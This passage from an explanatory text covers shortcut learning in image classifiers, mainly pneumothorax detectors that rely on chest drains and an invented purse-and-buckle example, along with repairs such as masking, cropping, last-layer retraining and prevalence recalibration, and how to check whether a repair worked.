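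After the repair, the AUC on X-rays without drains rose in all five test collections, from 0.817 to 0.861 in one and from 0.701 to 0.898 in another. The share of missed cases that had no drain fell from 84% to 32%. These results are the best evidence here that a repair can help the patients who matter most, but the agent changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the balancing contributed. At its default setting, the repaired classifier still missed about a third of the cases without drains.

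#### Masking the companion

Singla and colleagues suggest masking features that carry too much weight, such as the buckle, in the training images. A purse with its buckle painted over is in effect a new example of a purse without one, so the network has to use the handle and the leather. They didn't test this. If you mask only purses, the network could learn that a painted patch means "purse", so images of other classes need similar patches too. It also seems sensible to leave some buckles visible, since a buckle is real evidence for a purse.

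Cropping is a cruder form of masking. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, cropped each X-ray to the lungs before classifying it, and the AUC was 0.941 both with and without tubes. Three earlier classifiers lost 5% to 9% of their AUC on cases without tubes. But the test set contained only 39 pneumothoraces without tubes, and the new network was trained on different data, so cropping may not explain all of the improvement. A second classifier in the same study used only patches from the top and bottom of the lungs, and its AUC still fell from 0.946 to 0.878 without tubes.

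Graf and colleagues also used a tube detector to look for pneumothoraces that radiologists had missed. They searched 20,000 studies for X-rays in which their system found a pneumothorax but no tube, and the radiologist's report mentioned no pneumothorax. They found 62, and a radiologist confirmed that nine were missed cases.

Another option is to show the network where the disease is, though this requires someone to mark the images. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) used annotations within the images during training to reduce the bias from chest tubes.

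#### Changing what the network learns

In *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) reserve part of the network's features for objects that appear without their usual context and let the rest represent object and context together. They report less dependence on context on four datasets, and the design is meant to preserve accuracy when the usual context is present.

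If you use a training penalty instead, it has to cover the companion's absence as well as its presence, as in the skin-lesion experiments.

#### Editing the last layer

Setting the buckle unit's weight to zero would make the error worse in the invented purse network. The misclassified purse has a margin of −0.2, which includes +0.2 from its weak buckle activation, so removing that contribution lowers the margin to −0.4. A better repair is to put more weight on the evidence the purse does have. Raising the handle's weight difference from 1 to 1.5 would add 0.45 to the margin and correct the answer, even with the buckle weight unchanged.

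Retraining the last layer on balanced data can find such weights automatically. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, compared this with several other repairs. In their training data, 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other patients had none. They tested whether a standard network could distinguish pneumothorax patients without a drain from patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. Its AUC was 0.23, so it usually ranked the wrong patient higher. Retraining the last layer raised the AUC to 0.45.

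Their own method did better by adjusting the scores afterwards. A classifier learns that pneumothorax is common among patients with drains and rare among the rest, and its scores reflect this. If π_g is the share of patients in group g who have the disease, you can convert a score r to what it would be if the share were π* in every group:

r* = (π*/π_g) r / [(π*/π_g) r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π_g))(1 − r)]

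Suppose the disease affects 75% of patients with drains and 25% of those without, and you choose π* = 0.5. A score of 0.40 for a patient without a drain becomes 0.67, and a score of 0.60 for a patient with one becomes 0.33. Unlike SpuFix, this correction directly raises the score when the companion is absent. In practice, Kina and Petersen fit a separate correction for each group on validation data. This raised the AUC on the reversed combination from 0.23 to 0.73, though the test set had only 100 X-rays.

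They conclude that the encoder had kept the signs of disease and that the error came mostly from the head. That seems right, but the repair is less useful to an emergency department than you would expect from the figure. The formula never changes the order of patients within a group, so if no one in the waiting room has a drain, the classifier ranks the patients exactly as before and only flags disease more readily. Recalibration can't produce the kind of improvement that Zhao and colleagues achieved on X-rays without drains.

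#### Checking the repaired classifier

Checking a repair requires measuring the error rate separately for objects with and without the companion, and counting false alarms when the companion appears alone. An average error rate can hide a failure, and so can a narrower gap between the two groups. If a repaired classifier missed 42% of purses both with and without a buckle, the gap would be gone, but the classifier would still miss as many purses without a buckle as before. A successful repair would lower the miss rate for purses without a buckle from 42% towards 21%, while leaving the rate for purses with a buckle about the same.
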